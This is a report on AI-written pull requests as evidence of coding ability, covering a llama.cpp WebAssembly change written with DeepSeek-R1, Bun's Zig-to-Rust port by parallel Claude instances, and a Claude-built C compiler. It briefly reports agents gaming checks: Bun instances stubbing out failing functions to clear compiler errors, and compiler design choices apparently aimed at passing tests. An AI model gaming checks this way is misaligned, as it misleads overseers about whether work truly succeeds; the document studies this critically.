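# AI-written pull requests as public evidence of what models can do in software engineering

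## What did the llama.cpp pull request written with DeepSeek-R1 show?

Programmers keep many software projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Each project there has a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change. A program called git keeps that history. Someone who wants to change the project opens a pull request, a proposal to add one or more commits (recorded changes). A maintainer, who has the right to accept changes and the duty to keep the project working, can merge the proposal into the main code or close it. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can now write such changes too. Developers and AI companies often point to an AI-written pull request, one whose code came mostly from a model, as proof of what the model can do.

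On 27 January 2025, Xuan-Son Nguyen, a developer who uses the name ngxson on GitHub, opened pull request 11453 to llama.cpp, an open-source C++ library for running large language models quickly on ordinary processors (Cai, 2025, *Optimize Llama.cpp with Arm I8MM instruction*). The pull request made part of the library's arithmetic faster inside a web browser. In the description, Nguyen credited 99% of the code to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week before, and said he wrote the tests and the prompts (ngxson, 2025, *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD*). He meant the change to prove that language models can now write "good low-level code", and that a model can even optimise its own code.

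For the llama.cpp pull request, the prompts, the timings, the author's account of what failed and a close review are all public, so anyone can check each part of the claim. Many similar demonstrations give outsiders only the finished code and a short description.

### What the routines do

Running a language model comes down mostly to dot products: take two equally long lists of numbers, multiply them pair by pair, add up the results. One list holds the model's weights, which training fixed, and the other holds values that the model has computed from the current text. To save memory and time llama.cpp quantises both lists, meaning that it stores them as blocks of small whole numbers with a scale factor for each block. In the format called Q8_0 a block holds 32 one-byte integers, and the dot product of a block of weights with a block of text values is

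$$\sum_{i=1}^{32} w_i x_i \;\approx\; d_w\, d_x \sum_{i=1}^{32} q_i\, p_i$$

where $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the stored integers and $d_w$ and $d_x$ are the two scales. The sum on the right is the part worth speeding up, since the program repeats it an enormous number of times.

Ordinary code, called scalar code, works through the 32 pairs one at a time. SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions apply one operation to a register of numbers at once. WebAssembly, the compact, machine-like language in which browsers run compiled programs, has SIMD instructions for 128-bit registers, which can each hold sixteen one-byte integers. Contributors to *ggml*, the arithmetic library inside llama.cpp, noted in June 2026 that WebAssembly has no instruction that multiplies bytes by bytes. The code therefore first has to widen the integers to two bytes, so that only eight fit in a register. A single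 instruction then multiplies eight pairs and adds neighbouring products, which leaves four partial sums.

Each family of processors needs its own version of such a routine. llama.cpp already had SIMD versions for ARM chips (using NEON instructions) and for Intel and AMD chips (using AVX), but in the browser these formats still ran as scalar code. The merged pull request, *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD*, adds seven dot-product routines for WebAssembly and one routine that quantises text values, about 690 lines in one C file.

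### Speed and accuracy

ngxson timed one small model, a Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, on seven processor threads before and after the change. He measured reading a prompt and generating text separately, each at four lengths from 32 to 256 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

| Weight format | Speed-up, reading | Speed-up, generating | Perplexity, scalar | Perplexity, SIMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
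| Q8_0 | 2.62–2.82 | 2.42–2.56 | 8.599 | 8.606 |
| Q4_0 | 2.71–2.86 | 2.52–2.56 | 9.090 | 9.098 |
| Q4_K_M | 1.92–2.00 | 2.00–2.05 | 8.715 | 8.728 |
| Q5_K_L | 1.79–1.83 | 1.95–2.02 | 8.552 | 8.552 |

In absolute terms, the Q8_0 file went from 27 generated tokens a second to 70 in the shortest test.

Perplexity serves here as a check that the faster arithmetic still computes the same model. It measures how badly a model predicts a text. With $p_i$ as the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next,

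$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big)$$

A perplexity of 8.6 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, about the same as in a choice among 8.6 equally likely tokens. A misplaced shift or a wrong sign in one of the routines would usually raise perplexity sharply. In these runs it rose in all four formats, but by no more than 0.15%. Rounding differences probably explain the increase, though 2,048 tokens is a short text for detecting subtle errors. In a later test of five routines on their own, the old and new code returned totals that agreed to about one part in three million, which also suggests that the differences come from rounding.

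The speed-up is real and the output hardly changed, but it is hard to judge how impressive the speed-up is. The table compares the new code only with scalar code, and nobody in the thread had an expert's WebAssembly version of the same routines to compare it with. In June 2026 *ggml* gained a WebAssembly SIMD routine for Q4_1, a format that the 2025 change had left out, and it ran 3.42 times as fast as the scalar version (258 nanoseconds a call instead of 881). That is the timing of one routine and not of a whole model, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it suggests that moving from scalar code to SIMD brings roughly a two- or threefold gain in this setting, whoever writes the code.

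### One Sunday in a chat window

ngxson, in *convert ARM NEON to WASM SIMD prompt*, published his prompts with a short account of the work. It took him one Sunday on DeepSeek's free chat site, at three to five minutes of thinking per answer, and saved him another weekend. The idea had come to him while he was trying to make a small model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate it) run faster in the browser, which is the loose sense in which the model was optimising "its own code".

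The prompts gave R1 a good deal of help. For simpler formats such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, they included the ARM and WebAssembly routines for a neighbouring format, along with the ARM routine for the target format. R1 then had to write the WebAssembly routine for the target format, and it got these right on the first try.

The K formats pack their weights in a more complex way, and ngxson usually had to prompt R1 four to eight more times for them, though he recalled that Q4_K had worked at once. He describes the K routines as new code that he asked R1 to invent. That overstates the task, at least for the prompts he published, because they include ARM and AVX versions of the target routine and a finished WebAssembly routine for Q4_K. The Q4_K routine matches the one in the merged code, so ngxson seems to have given R1 one of its earlier answers as an example.

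R1 worked as a chat model without tools, so it could not compile, run or time code. The author did this himself and reported the results in the chat. In one prompt, he tells the model that its last attempt "compiles, but give inaccurate result" and asks for an improvement.

Code in the comments under the prompts shows how much this checking contributed. A commenter, hjortholm, gave DeepSeek the Q8_0 task again and pasted the answers. One answer included a prediction that the inner loop would run four to eight times faster, with no measurement to support it. A follow-up handled two blocks per step, and the predicted gain was a further 10 to 20%. The follow-up code is wrong because it adds the four partial sums of the first block to the four of the second, position by position, then multiplies two positions by the first block's scale, $s_0$, and two by the second's, $s_1$. If the first block's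 partial sums are $a, b, c, d$ and the second block's are all zero, the code returns $s_0(a+b)+s_1(c+d)$ instead of $s_0(a+b+c+d)$. A comparison with the scalar routine on ordinary data would have exposed the error, and ngxson was comparing his routines in that way before he accepted them.

### The buffer overflow

On 30 January a reviewer called camel-cdr, who had never used WebAssembly and could not run the code, found its most serious fault by reading it closely.

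The fault was in the routine that quantises text values. For each block of 256 one-byte integers, it also stores an array of sixteen sums, one per group of sixteen integers. Each sum takes two bytes, so the array takes 16 × 2 = 32 bytes. When a block was all zeros, the generated code cleared the sums with a command covering 16 × 4 = 64 bytes, as though each sum took four bytes. The command therefore wrote zeros over the 32 bytes past the end of the array. This is a buffer overflow, a common cause of crashes and security holes.

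The published speed and perplexity figures did not reveal the error, which is not surprising. The faulty line runs only when all 256 values are zero, and ordinary text should seldom produce that. When the line does run, the stray zeros mostly land on the start of the next block, because ggml stores the sums at the end of each block, and the loop then overwrites them. After the last block, however, they may overwrite other data. Tests on typical inputs are unlikely to catch this kind of error, but someone who knows the width of the entries can spot it by reading the code.

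ngxson had a plausible explanation. He had reused a chat about one of the dot-product routines, where a similar-looking line correctly clears eight four-byte numbers, and he had never told the model how the array of sums was laid out. The model had to guess. The merged version drops the line altogether.

The same reviewer, camel-cdr, also improved the routine. To choose a scale, the routine has to find the value furthest from zero and its sign. R1's version searched for the largest absolute value and used a bit-selection instruction to keep track of the signed number. camel-cdr suggested tracking the minimum and maximum instead, then picking between them at the end. This was an untested sketch, but it looked faster in a tool that estimates the speed of machine code. ngxson found it much easier to understand than R1's version, tested it and adopted it, with camel-cdr as co-author of the commit.

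Commenters also raised smaller issues. A project member asked why the code clamped values to a range they could not leave; ngxson agreed, checked with DeepSeek, and removed the clamp. Another reader noticed that the Q2_K routine lacked `restrict`, a keyword programmers use to tell the compiler that two pointers do not refer to overlapping memory. *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD* still lacks it in that routine. The speed and perplexity tables date from the original description, before these edits. ngxson said he would rerun the perplexity test but posted no new table in the thread.

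### Translating a routine and finding a better one

Q6_K was the hardest format to convert. It stores four bits of each six-bit weight in one array and the other two in a second array, where four weights share a byte. The code has to join these pieces and subtract 32 before it can multiply. R1 never produced a correct SIMD version of the whole routine, and ngxson labelled his full prompt for it "HARD" and noted that it always failed. He eventually succeeded with a prompt that contained only the scalar code, a warning that the function was very sensitive, and a hint to concentrate on the multiplication loop. R1 converted that loop and left the unpacking unchanged. camel-cdr sketched a way to convert the unpacking too, but ngxson had no time to try it and reported that R1's own attempts at this part had always failed.

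netrunnereve, a contributor who had worked on many of the project's AVX routines, built a wider objection on this. Porting a routine to SIMD, netrunnereve wrote, is not what takes the time. The time goes into low-level optimisation: studying the assembly, looking up how long each instruction takes, counting registers, keeping every part of the processor busy. The best answer also changes from chip to chip. And since even a bad SIMD routine often beats scalar code, a gain over scalar code says little about any of this. To netrunnereve the Q6_K routine, which R1 had written without a SIMD example to follow, looked clearly worse than the others, and a guess put it at only about 50% faster than scalar.

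ngxson answered with timings of single routines:

| Routine | Before (ms) | After (ms) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 2,126 | 772 | 2.8 |
| Q3_K | 1,750 | 824 | 2.1 |
| Q4_K | 1,263 | 670 | 1.9 |
| Q5_K | 1,997 | 790 | 2.5 |
| Q6_K | 1,232 | 677 | 1.8 |

The guess was too low. Q6_K gained the least of the five, but only by a small margin, and after the change it ran about as fast as Q4_K. The reply doesn't answer the broader objection, because these numbers are again all comparisons with scalar code. In a passage that netrunnereve quotes, the writer, evidently ngxson, concedes that generated code cannot compare with a human engineer's work. He reasons that he could easily prompt a model to produce different working code with the same performance.

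In April 2026, a developer called Simlowker vectorised the leftover loop in a fork (a separate copy of the repository). The average time per call fell from 357.8 to 349.9 nanoseconds, a gain of 2.3%, with identical output. Even this gain may be noise, because the old version's timings varied by 8% over four runs, which makes its average uncertain by about 14 nanoseconds, more than the 8-nanosecond difference. Simlowker explained the small gain by saying that the compiler had already been turning much of the scalar loop into SIMD instructions. If so, the loop that R1 could not vectorise barely slowed the code, at least with that compiler. Two knowledgeable readers had picked it out as a weakness, which suggests that people also find it hard to judge the speed of code by reading it.

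### Reception and merge

Spectators praised the pull request before it was reviewed. Willison (2025), in *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD*, linked to it on the day it opened, and many people came to the thread, several of them to witness what they saw as history. One thanked the author on 28 January for "giving me confidence in the reliability of using AI". Two days later, camel-cdr reported the buffer overflow and credited another spectator, 0x3C50, with predicting it. 0x3C50 had joked on the first day about waiting for the first AI-generated buffer overflow. A user whose team runs llama.cpp for customers in secure settings asked whether a model behind a foreign company's website could slip a backdoor into the code, and whether anyone would check. Other spectators replied, but the maintainers did not address the question in the thread.

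Georgi Gerganov, who founded llama.cpp, approved the change a few days before the merge. He wrote "Haven't run any tests myself" and added that the project could fix any lingering issues later. This carried limited risk because the new routines compile only for WebAssembly, so a fault in them could not reach users on other platforms. But his approval adds no independent measurement. ngxson put a public browser version online, did some more testing of his own and merged the change on 12 February. The evidence that the code works consists of ngxson's tests and what camel-cdr and a few others caught by reading the code.

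The maintainers of llama.cpp would probably not accept the same pull request now. In December 2025 they adopted a rule against pull requests that are "fully or predominantly AI-generated", and the rule is still in a copy of the contributor instructions from June 2026. The text that Debian packaged with llama.cpp in early 2026 allows generated code if a person has edited it extensively, fully understands it and can debug it.

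netrunnereve said the objection would no longer hold if a model could read the requirements, use tools, build and benchmark by itself, then debug and try again. R1 in a chat window did none of that. Coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running tests, now routinely compile, test and benchmark their own work, which covers most of what ngxson did between prompts. The long struggle with Q6_K is therefore evidence about a chat model of January 2025 and a poor guide to what a current agent would do with the same routine.

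The table below sets his claims, and some that spectators read into the pull request, against this record.

| Claim | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| R1 could write working SIMD code for WebAssembly | Shown | Seven dot-product routines run with almost unchanged output, one of them only partly converted |
| The change roughly doubles speed in the browser, or better | Shown | 1.8 to 2.9 times scalar speed, on one small model, by the author's own measurements |
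| R1 wrote 99% of the code | Partly shown | The prompts are public, but the percentage is the author's estimate, and a reviewer's code replaced part of one routine |
| The code was good low-level code | Partly shown | Fast and accurate on ordinary text; it arrived with a buffer overflow and a needless clamp |
| R1 could write a new routine without a SIMD example | Partly shown | Q6_K worked only after many failures, once the author had narrowed the task to one loop |
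| A model can optimise its own code | Partly shown | The code speeds up software that runs small relatives of R1; a person chose the target and did all the testing |
| R1 could match an expert at optimisation | Not addressed | Nobody compared its routines with an expert's WebAssembly versions |
| Such code is reliable without human checking | Not addressed | The author tested the routines and others reviewed them; one chosen success gives no failure rate |
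| The result carries over to other kinds of programming | Not addressed | All eight routines do closely related arithmetic in one file |

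## What do million-line demonstrations show?

The llama.cpp change was about 690 lines long, short enough for one careful reader to find a buffer overflow in it. In 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two demonstrations that are far too big to review that way. One is pull request 30412 to Bun, a JavaScript runtime, which added about a million lines and moved the program from one language to another. The other is a 100,000-line C compiler that Claude wrote from scratch. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read the Bun change once. Trust in code of this size rests mostly on automatic checks, so the strength of these demonstrations as evidence largely depends on how good those checks are.

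### Why Bun changed language

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, for example on servers. It also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought Bun in December 2025.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says Bun left Zig because of memory bugs. A program has to release each piece of memory once, after its last use. If it does so too early, later code works on memory that now belongs to something else (a use-after-free). Releasing memory twice can corrupt it, and never releasing it is a leak. Bun is unusually exposed to these mistakes because a garbage collector manages its JavaScript objects while Bun's own code has to manage the rest. Rust, another low-level language, releases memory automatically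 when a value goes out of scope, and its compiler rejects code that could use or free the memory afterwards, except in blocks marked `unsafe`, where it permits operations it cannot check.

The old code had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew it well would need about a year to port it by hand, with no time for fixes or new features, and that Bun would therefore never have done it. With the model, he translated the code mechanically, file by file, keeping its structure and behaviour and leaving the work of making the Rust more natural for later. Every piece of Rust therefore had a Zig original to match.

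### The port, step by step

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a porting guide. A group of Claude instances (separate runs of the model, each with its own working text) then worked out and recorded how long the memory for every data field in the code had to stay valid. Other instances looked for faults in both documents, which Sumner also read.

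Sumner next tried the process on three files. For each, one instance wrote the Rust, two compared it with the Zig and the guides, and a fourth applied their corrections. He then started the same loop on all 1,448 Zig files, but it broke down after about two minutes because the instances shared one copy of the repository and were running git commands that hid or discarded each other's work. He banned those commands and split 64 instances evenly across four copies. At peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code ran yet.

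The reviewing instances saw only the proposed change, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. One of the bugs they caught was in code that closes pipes through a C library called libuv, which briefly keeps using a pipe's memory after the call. The generated Rust released that memory as soon as the call returned, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The move to Rust was meant to prevent this kind of bug, but the code compiled cleanly because Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does with a pointer.

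Once the files existed, the next step was to fix the errors the compiler reported. Sumner wanted the code in about 100 crates, Rust's units of compilation, and sorting out the circular dependencies between them exposed some 16,000 errors. A script ran the compiler's check on each crate, saved the errors by file and divided them among the 64 instances. At first, some instances cleared errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the instances stopped doing this within hours.

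After that, the Rust version had to pass Bun's existing test suite (its collection of automatic checks), which needed no translation because it was written in TypeScript. On the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May a build passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On Debian Linux alone, the suite ran 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 separate checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. The builds did not pass consistently, though. His chart shows some earlier builds that passed everywhere, but the one just before the merge had failures on every platform.

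Accounts of the rewrite differ on how long it took and how many commits it included. Sumner's own figures are 11 days, from 3 May to the merge on 14 May, and 6,778 commits, or 6,502 excluding merge commits. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines.

The model usage would have cost an outside customer about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. That covers 5.9 billion fresh input tokens, 72 billion tokens reused from cache and 690 million output tokens. It doesn't cover Sumner's time, the machines or anything after the merge. A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a thread on a Zig forum, objected that a traditional rewrite would have ended with idiomatic Rust, so the $165,000 paid for an unfinished job that would require more spending. This seems a fair objection about cost, since Sumner plans to keep refactoring. It is a weaker objection about capability, because his goal was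 a working translation.

### What the tests let through

By 8 July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so a program always evaluates its argument. Rust's release builds omit `debug_assert!` along with its argument. One such argument included the call that registered a file for live reloading, so live reloading failed for some React projects in release builds but worked in debug builds.

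Another regression came from a placeholder constant. An instance had written 64 where the Zig code computed 2,048, and left a comment that a later phase would put in the correct value, but none did. This lowered the limit on stored long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded. Reaching the limit also triggered an off-by-one error that the port had copied from the Zig code. Searching the code for such comments would have found this one without anyone reading a million lines.

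It is tempting to turn the test results into a failure rate. If $n$ independent cases, drawn at random from real use, all pass, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate $p$ is below the value at which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 60,624 tests, that would be about one failure in 20,000 uses if the tests were random draws from real use. However, they cover what Bun's developers thought of testing, and many of them exercise the same code. The more serious problem is that the instances kept changing the code until these tests passed, so a pass shows only that the port meets the suite. Judging how the port behaves elsewhere requires evidence that the instances were not working to satisfy, such as bug reports from users.

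Problems could also be in the `unsafe` blocks. In July these held about 27,000 of roughly 780,000 lines of Rust, or 3.5% (Sumner rounds it to 4%), and 78% of the blocks were a single line, typically a call into a C library. Zig has no such marker, so with the old code reviewers had no comparable list of places to look. The percentage is a poor measure of risk because one wrong line at the border with C can corrupt memory, as the libuv bug shows.

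### After the release

The port reached ordinary users with Bun 1.4 on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. Sumner had said he was confident enough in May to commit to the rewrite but not yet to release it. The delay isn't all due to Rust, because the release also brought many new features and, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3.

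Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, signing as jarred, 2026) listed 202 more fixed issues and labelled at least 14 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. Several affected everyday functions. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and a call that deletes a directory and its contents threw an error, which broke a widely used database package. Sumner did not separate faults caused by the port from those caused by other changes, and 1.4 also included rewrites of two networking modules, so the 14 can't be added to the earlier 19 as translation errors. The next day, Bun released version 1.4.2, which fixed two rare crashes and two more regressions, at least one of which was introduced in 1.4.1.

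The benefits are just as hard to attribute to Rust. The clearest is lower memory use. Building the same small project 2,000 times in one process took 6,745 MB in the last Zig version and 609 MB in the Rust one. Sumner says an earlier attempt to fix this in Zig was never merged because the team couldn't be confident in it. Outside the company, Prisma, which sells database and hosting services, ran a script that reproduced a known leak. The old version passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 MiB through 4,096. Other improvements have little to do with the language. Claude Code's processor use fell by more than half with version 1.4, but Sumner and colleagues credit changes to the garbage collector and the memory allocator. The port at first made the macOS program 5.5 MB smaller, but by the release it was about 1 MB larger than the last Zig version.

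### A C compiler with GCC as referee

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. C suits a demonstration well because it has a published standard, large test suites built up over decades, and GCC, a mature free compiler whose results anyone can compare with those of a new one.

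Sixteen agents worked at once, each in its own container (an isolated environment). A simple loop gave every agent a new session as soon as the last one ended. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository, and if two picked the same task, git forced the later one to choose again. Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions and produced 140 million tokens, which cost just under $20,000 in total. They had no internet access and used no libraries beyond Rust's standard library.

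Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, even if it was the wrong one. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks on every commit.

Work on the Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents. With a test suite, each agent could take a different failing test. But the kernel either starts or doesn't, so all sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was in files that GCC had compiled. If it failed, the agent gave more of the files back to GCC until it had narrowed down which ones caused the failure. This let different agents work on different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately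 but failed together, and finding these took a further search.

The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It built Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. On Intel-type processors, however, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 KB. Claude's compiler produced over 60 KB, so it calls GCC for that part. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

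The programs Claude's compiler produces are also slow. Carlini found them less efficient than GCC's output even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. In an independent comparison published the same month, *CCC vs GCC*, a developer called Harshanu built the database SQLite with both compilers. The version built with Claude's compiler gave correct results, but took about two hours to run a set of queries that an unoptimised GCC build finished in about ten seconds. Claude's compiler also compiled every C file in the Linux kernel, but the build failed at the linking stage.

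Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the source code that February. He considered it a competent textbook compiler, about what a strong team of undergraduates might have early in a project, and found that remarkable in itself. He also noticed design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C in general. The slowness of the compiled programs is consistent with this. Carlini assigned one agent to make them faster, but the GCC comparison he describes tested only whether a kernel worked.

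These results describe one model in early 2026. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same task. Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build large real projects. He tried hard to get Opus 4.6 to fix the remaining faults but didn't fully succeed. Bun's port, three months later, used a newer model.

### A specification and a judge

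| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5, pre-release | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Instances at once | Up to 64 | 16 |
| Time | 11 days | Two weeks |
| Cost at list prices | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Lines of code | 1,009,272 added | About 100,000 |
| Cost per line | 16 cents | 20 cents |
| What fixed the right behaviour | The Zig program | C as GCC compiles it |
| What judged the result | Bun's test suite | Compiler test suites, real programs, GCC |

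Before either project began, other people had specified in great detail what the finished program should do and built ways to check it. The agents could therefore work for days with little help, using failing tests and compiler errors to find what to work on next, and a person watching could measure their progress by the number of failures. This also makes it easy to check the central results, a kernel that starts and a test suite that passes on six platforms, without relying on anyone's opinion of the code.

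Developing software usually includes working out what it should do and writing tests along the way. Neither project provides much evidence about that part of the work, and a later section discusses whether such results carry over to it. The tests or reference program used to check the output can also take years to build. Bun's test suite had grown along with the product and GCC is decades old, but the $165,000 and $20,000 costs include none of that work.

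Even a very good test suite has gaps, and Bun's team has since worked on that assumption. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced a type checker for TypeScript (a form of JavaScript with declared types), ported from Microsoft's. It passed all 51,210 checks in the official conformance suite. Sumner wrote that for something so complex "conformance tests aren't enough", so the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared every error message with those from Microsoft's checker. Such a comparison covers cases that no test author thought of, but it requires a trusted program that already does the job.

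### Merging code that no one has read in full

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied to Sumner's post a day later in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He concedes that Sumner managed a port he had not thought the technology could handle ("But he did it"). His main objection is that Sumner's case for merging a million unreviewed lines assumes a test suite good enough to catch everything. Kelley asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the suite is that good.

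Sumner expected Rust's compiler to catch the memory errors that the tests had missed for years, and he used the tests to check that behaviour had stayed the same. This answers part of Kelley's argument. But neither the compiler nor the tests will catch a change in behaviour that no test covers. Most of the known regressions are of this sort, and Kelley's argument holds for them.

Whether the code was "unreviewed" is harder to settle. Two model instances reviewed each change, and Sumner checked that they were catching discrepancies and read a lot of the code himself alongside the Zig. He doesn't claim that any person read all of it, so the disagreement is over whether a model's review can stand in for a person's. The reviewing instances did find serious bugs, like the one with libuv. They also missed the vanishing `debug_assert!`, and since they run on the same model as the instances that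 wrote the code, they may well miss the same kinds of bugs. Sumner argues that the code is maintainable because it matches the Zig so closely that anyone who knew the Zig can follow it. That argument would presumably not persuade Kelley, who had long thought Bun's Zig badly written.

Kelley also disputes some of the benefits. Sumner attributes a speed gain of 2 to 5% to optimisation across the boundary between Rust and C++. Kelley replies that Zig had always offered this kind of optimisation, and that much of the saving in program size came from work Bun could have done in Zig. These objections weaken the argument for Rust more than the evidence about the model. The two also disagree about whether Bun was fuzzing its old code (feeding it masses of generated input to provoke crashes). Sumner describes fuzzing around the clock, while Kelley recalls the Bun team saying in calls that they did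 none, though both may be right if they are describing different periods.

Tero Piirainen, a web developer who had moved all his work to Bun, made a different complaint just before 1.4 came out. His *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a series of missed release dates, starting with 7 July. He counted over 5,000 open pull requests and, in one month, 15,800 commits from the project's bot compared with 790 from Sumner. He thinks the number of `unsafe` blocks undercuts the reason for the rewrite, and says the rewrite "feels more like an Anthropic ad".

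The missed dates are a useful corrective to the 11-day figure, because getting from the merge to a release took almost nine times as long. The commit counts show that people now write only a small part of Bun's changes. That raises the question of who could keep up with the changes, but it isn't evidence of bad code. His point about `unsafe` is the weakest, because most of the Rust lies outside the `unsafe` blocks, where the compiler's guarantees still hold.

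Others thought the process was sound. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious and well executed, and Willison (2026) calls it extremely sophisticated engineering with agents. Both were responding to Sumner's description of how he worked.

Production use is stronger evidence. Claude Code has run on the Rust port since 17 June, and Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison searched his own copy and found the version number of an unreleased Bun, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the port. After two months of heavy use without an outcry, frequent crashes in Claude Code are unlikely. But it is one application and uses only some of Bun's functions. Reports of faults in others followed soon after the wider release in August.

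After the merge, the team also set up new fuzzing for Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests with fixes. That is a good result for the parsers, but Sumner's post opens with a sample of 13 memory and crash bugs from the last Zig version, and only one was in a parser. The rest were in areas such as networking, compression and encryption, where the evidence comes from Rust's compiler, the older tests and fuzzing, 11 rounds of security review by another Claude product, and user reports.

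Most of the people in this argument have something at stake. Anthropic sells access to the models, owns Bun and employs both Sumner and Carlini, whose posts advertise what its customers might do. Sumner discloses his position at the top of his post, and Carlini lists his compiler's faults and writes that he worries about programmers deploying software they have never verified. Prisma launched a hosting product on the Rust port. Kelley's foundation lost $60,000 a year when Bun stopped paying, and Zig lost its best-known user, though Kelley says he was glad to see Bun go. Anyone can download the compiler and try it, or run Bun's tests, but only Anthropic can check the token counts and Claude Code's usage data, and only Anthropic knows whether it tried other projects of this size that failed.

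## How can an outsider tell what the model did and what people did?

ngxson, Sumner and Carlini each described at length how they had divided the work with a model. Most AI-written pull requests come with much less. Someone who finds one on GitHub has to infer the division from an account name, a line in a commit message or a sentence in the description, and the contributor controls nearly all of these.

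### Traces in the repository

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) separates agent pull requests, which a coding agent prepared as a whole, from the rest in about 4,000 GitHub repositories. Where an existing dataset had no label, Farrag looked at the account that opened the pull request, the name of its branch (the separate line of commits that holds the change) and the text of its description.

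The coding agents Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts. Outsiders can't easily fake this, so a bot account is good evidence that the agent prepared the pull request. It doesn't show who asked for the work or how closely that person directed it. Farrag tried to find the person behind each pull request from assignees, review requests and "Requested by" lines, but this also picked up people who had only reviewed the work. Developers can also add their own commits to a bot's pull request, as they have in Microsoft's dotnet/runtime repository, which a later section covers.

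Counting bot accounts also misses many agent pull requests, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and usually Cursor, work under the developer's own account. Pull requests from these three agents drew 53% of the 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests that Farrag studied. Researchers have to find them through branch names that begin with `claude/`, `codex/` or `cursor/`, or through text such as "Generated with Claude Code" in the description. These marks usually mean an agent was involved, but a developer can rename the branch or delete the text in seconds. A person can also write commits by hand on a branch whose name begins with `claude/`.

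A commit message can end with a line such as `Co-authored-by`, followed by a name. This line is part of the project's history, so it is in every copy of the repository, while pull request descriptions stay on GitHub. But it applies to the whole commit and doesn't show how much the co-author contributed. camel-cdr was credited as a co-author in llama.cpp for a better way of choosing a scale in one routine, and the same line could equally credit someone who wrote half the code.

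Published prompts and session logs (records of the messages, tool calls and results in an agent's run) are far more informative. They show what the model had to work from and how often a person stepped in. For example, ngxson's prompts show that R1 was given ARM and AVX versions when it wrote routines he called new. But the developer chooses what to publish, and an outsider can't tell whether a session is missing. Running the prompts again is only a rough check because the model may answer differently each time.

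### What developers choose to declare

The remaining evidence is the contributor's own statement. For *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (2025), Kashif, Liang and Tahir searched GitHub for code comments like "generated by ChatGPT" and collected 613 files. About a third of the comments only said that AI had produced the code. Another third gave some context, such as the prompt or the date, and 48 mentioned that a person had modified the result. One developer described a file as 75% human and 25% AI, which nobody else can verify.

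A search for declarations can't show how often developers leave them out, so the researchers also surveyed 111 developers. Of these, 76.6% always or sometimes declared generated code and 23.4% never did. Some didn't declare it because they had changed the code extensively. Others saw no need because they considered using a model much like getting help from online documentation or a forum.

The first of these reasons could bias collections of declared code. If developers are more likely to label output they have hardly touched, such a collection will contain too much raw output and too little reworked code, making it a poor sample of what models and people produce together. The survey is small, over a third of its respondents worked in Pakistan, and nearly all used ChatGPT. It mostly describes habits from before coding agents. Developers using a chat model had to make an effort to declare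 the code, whereas those using an agent that signs its own work have to make an effort to hide it. More recent declaration rates could therefore be quite different.

### The Linux kernel tries a tag and drops it

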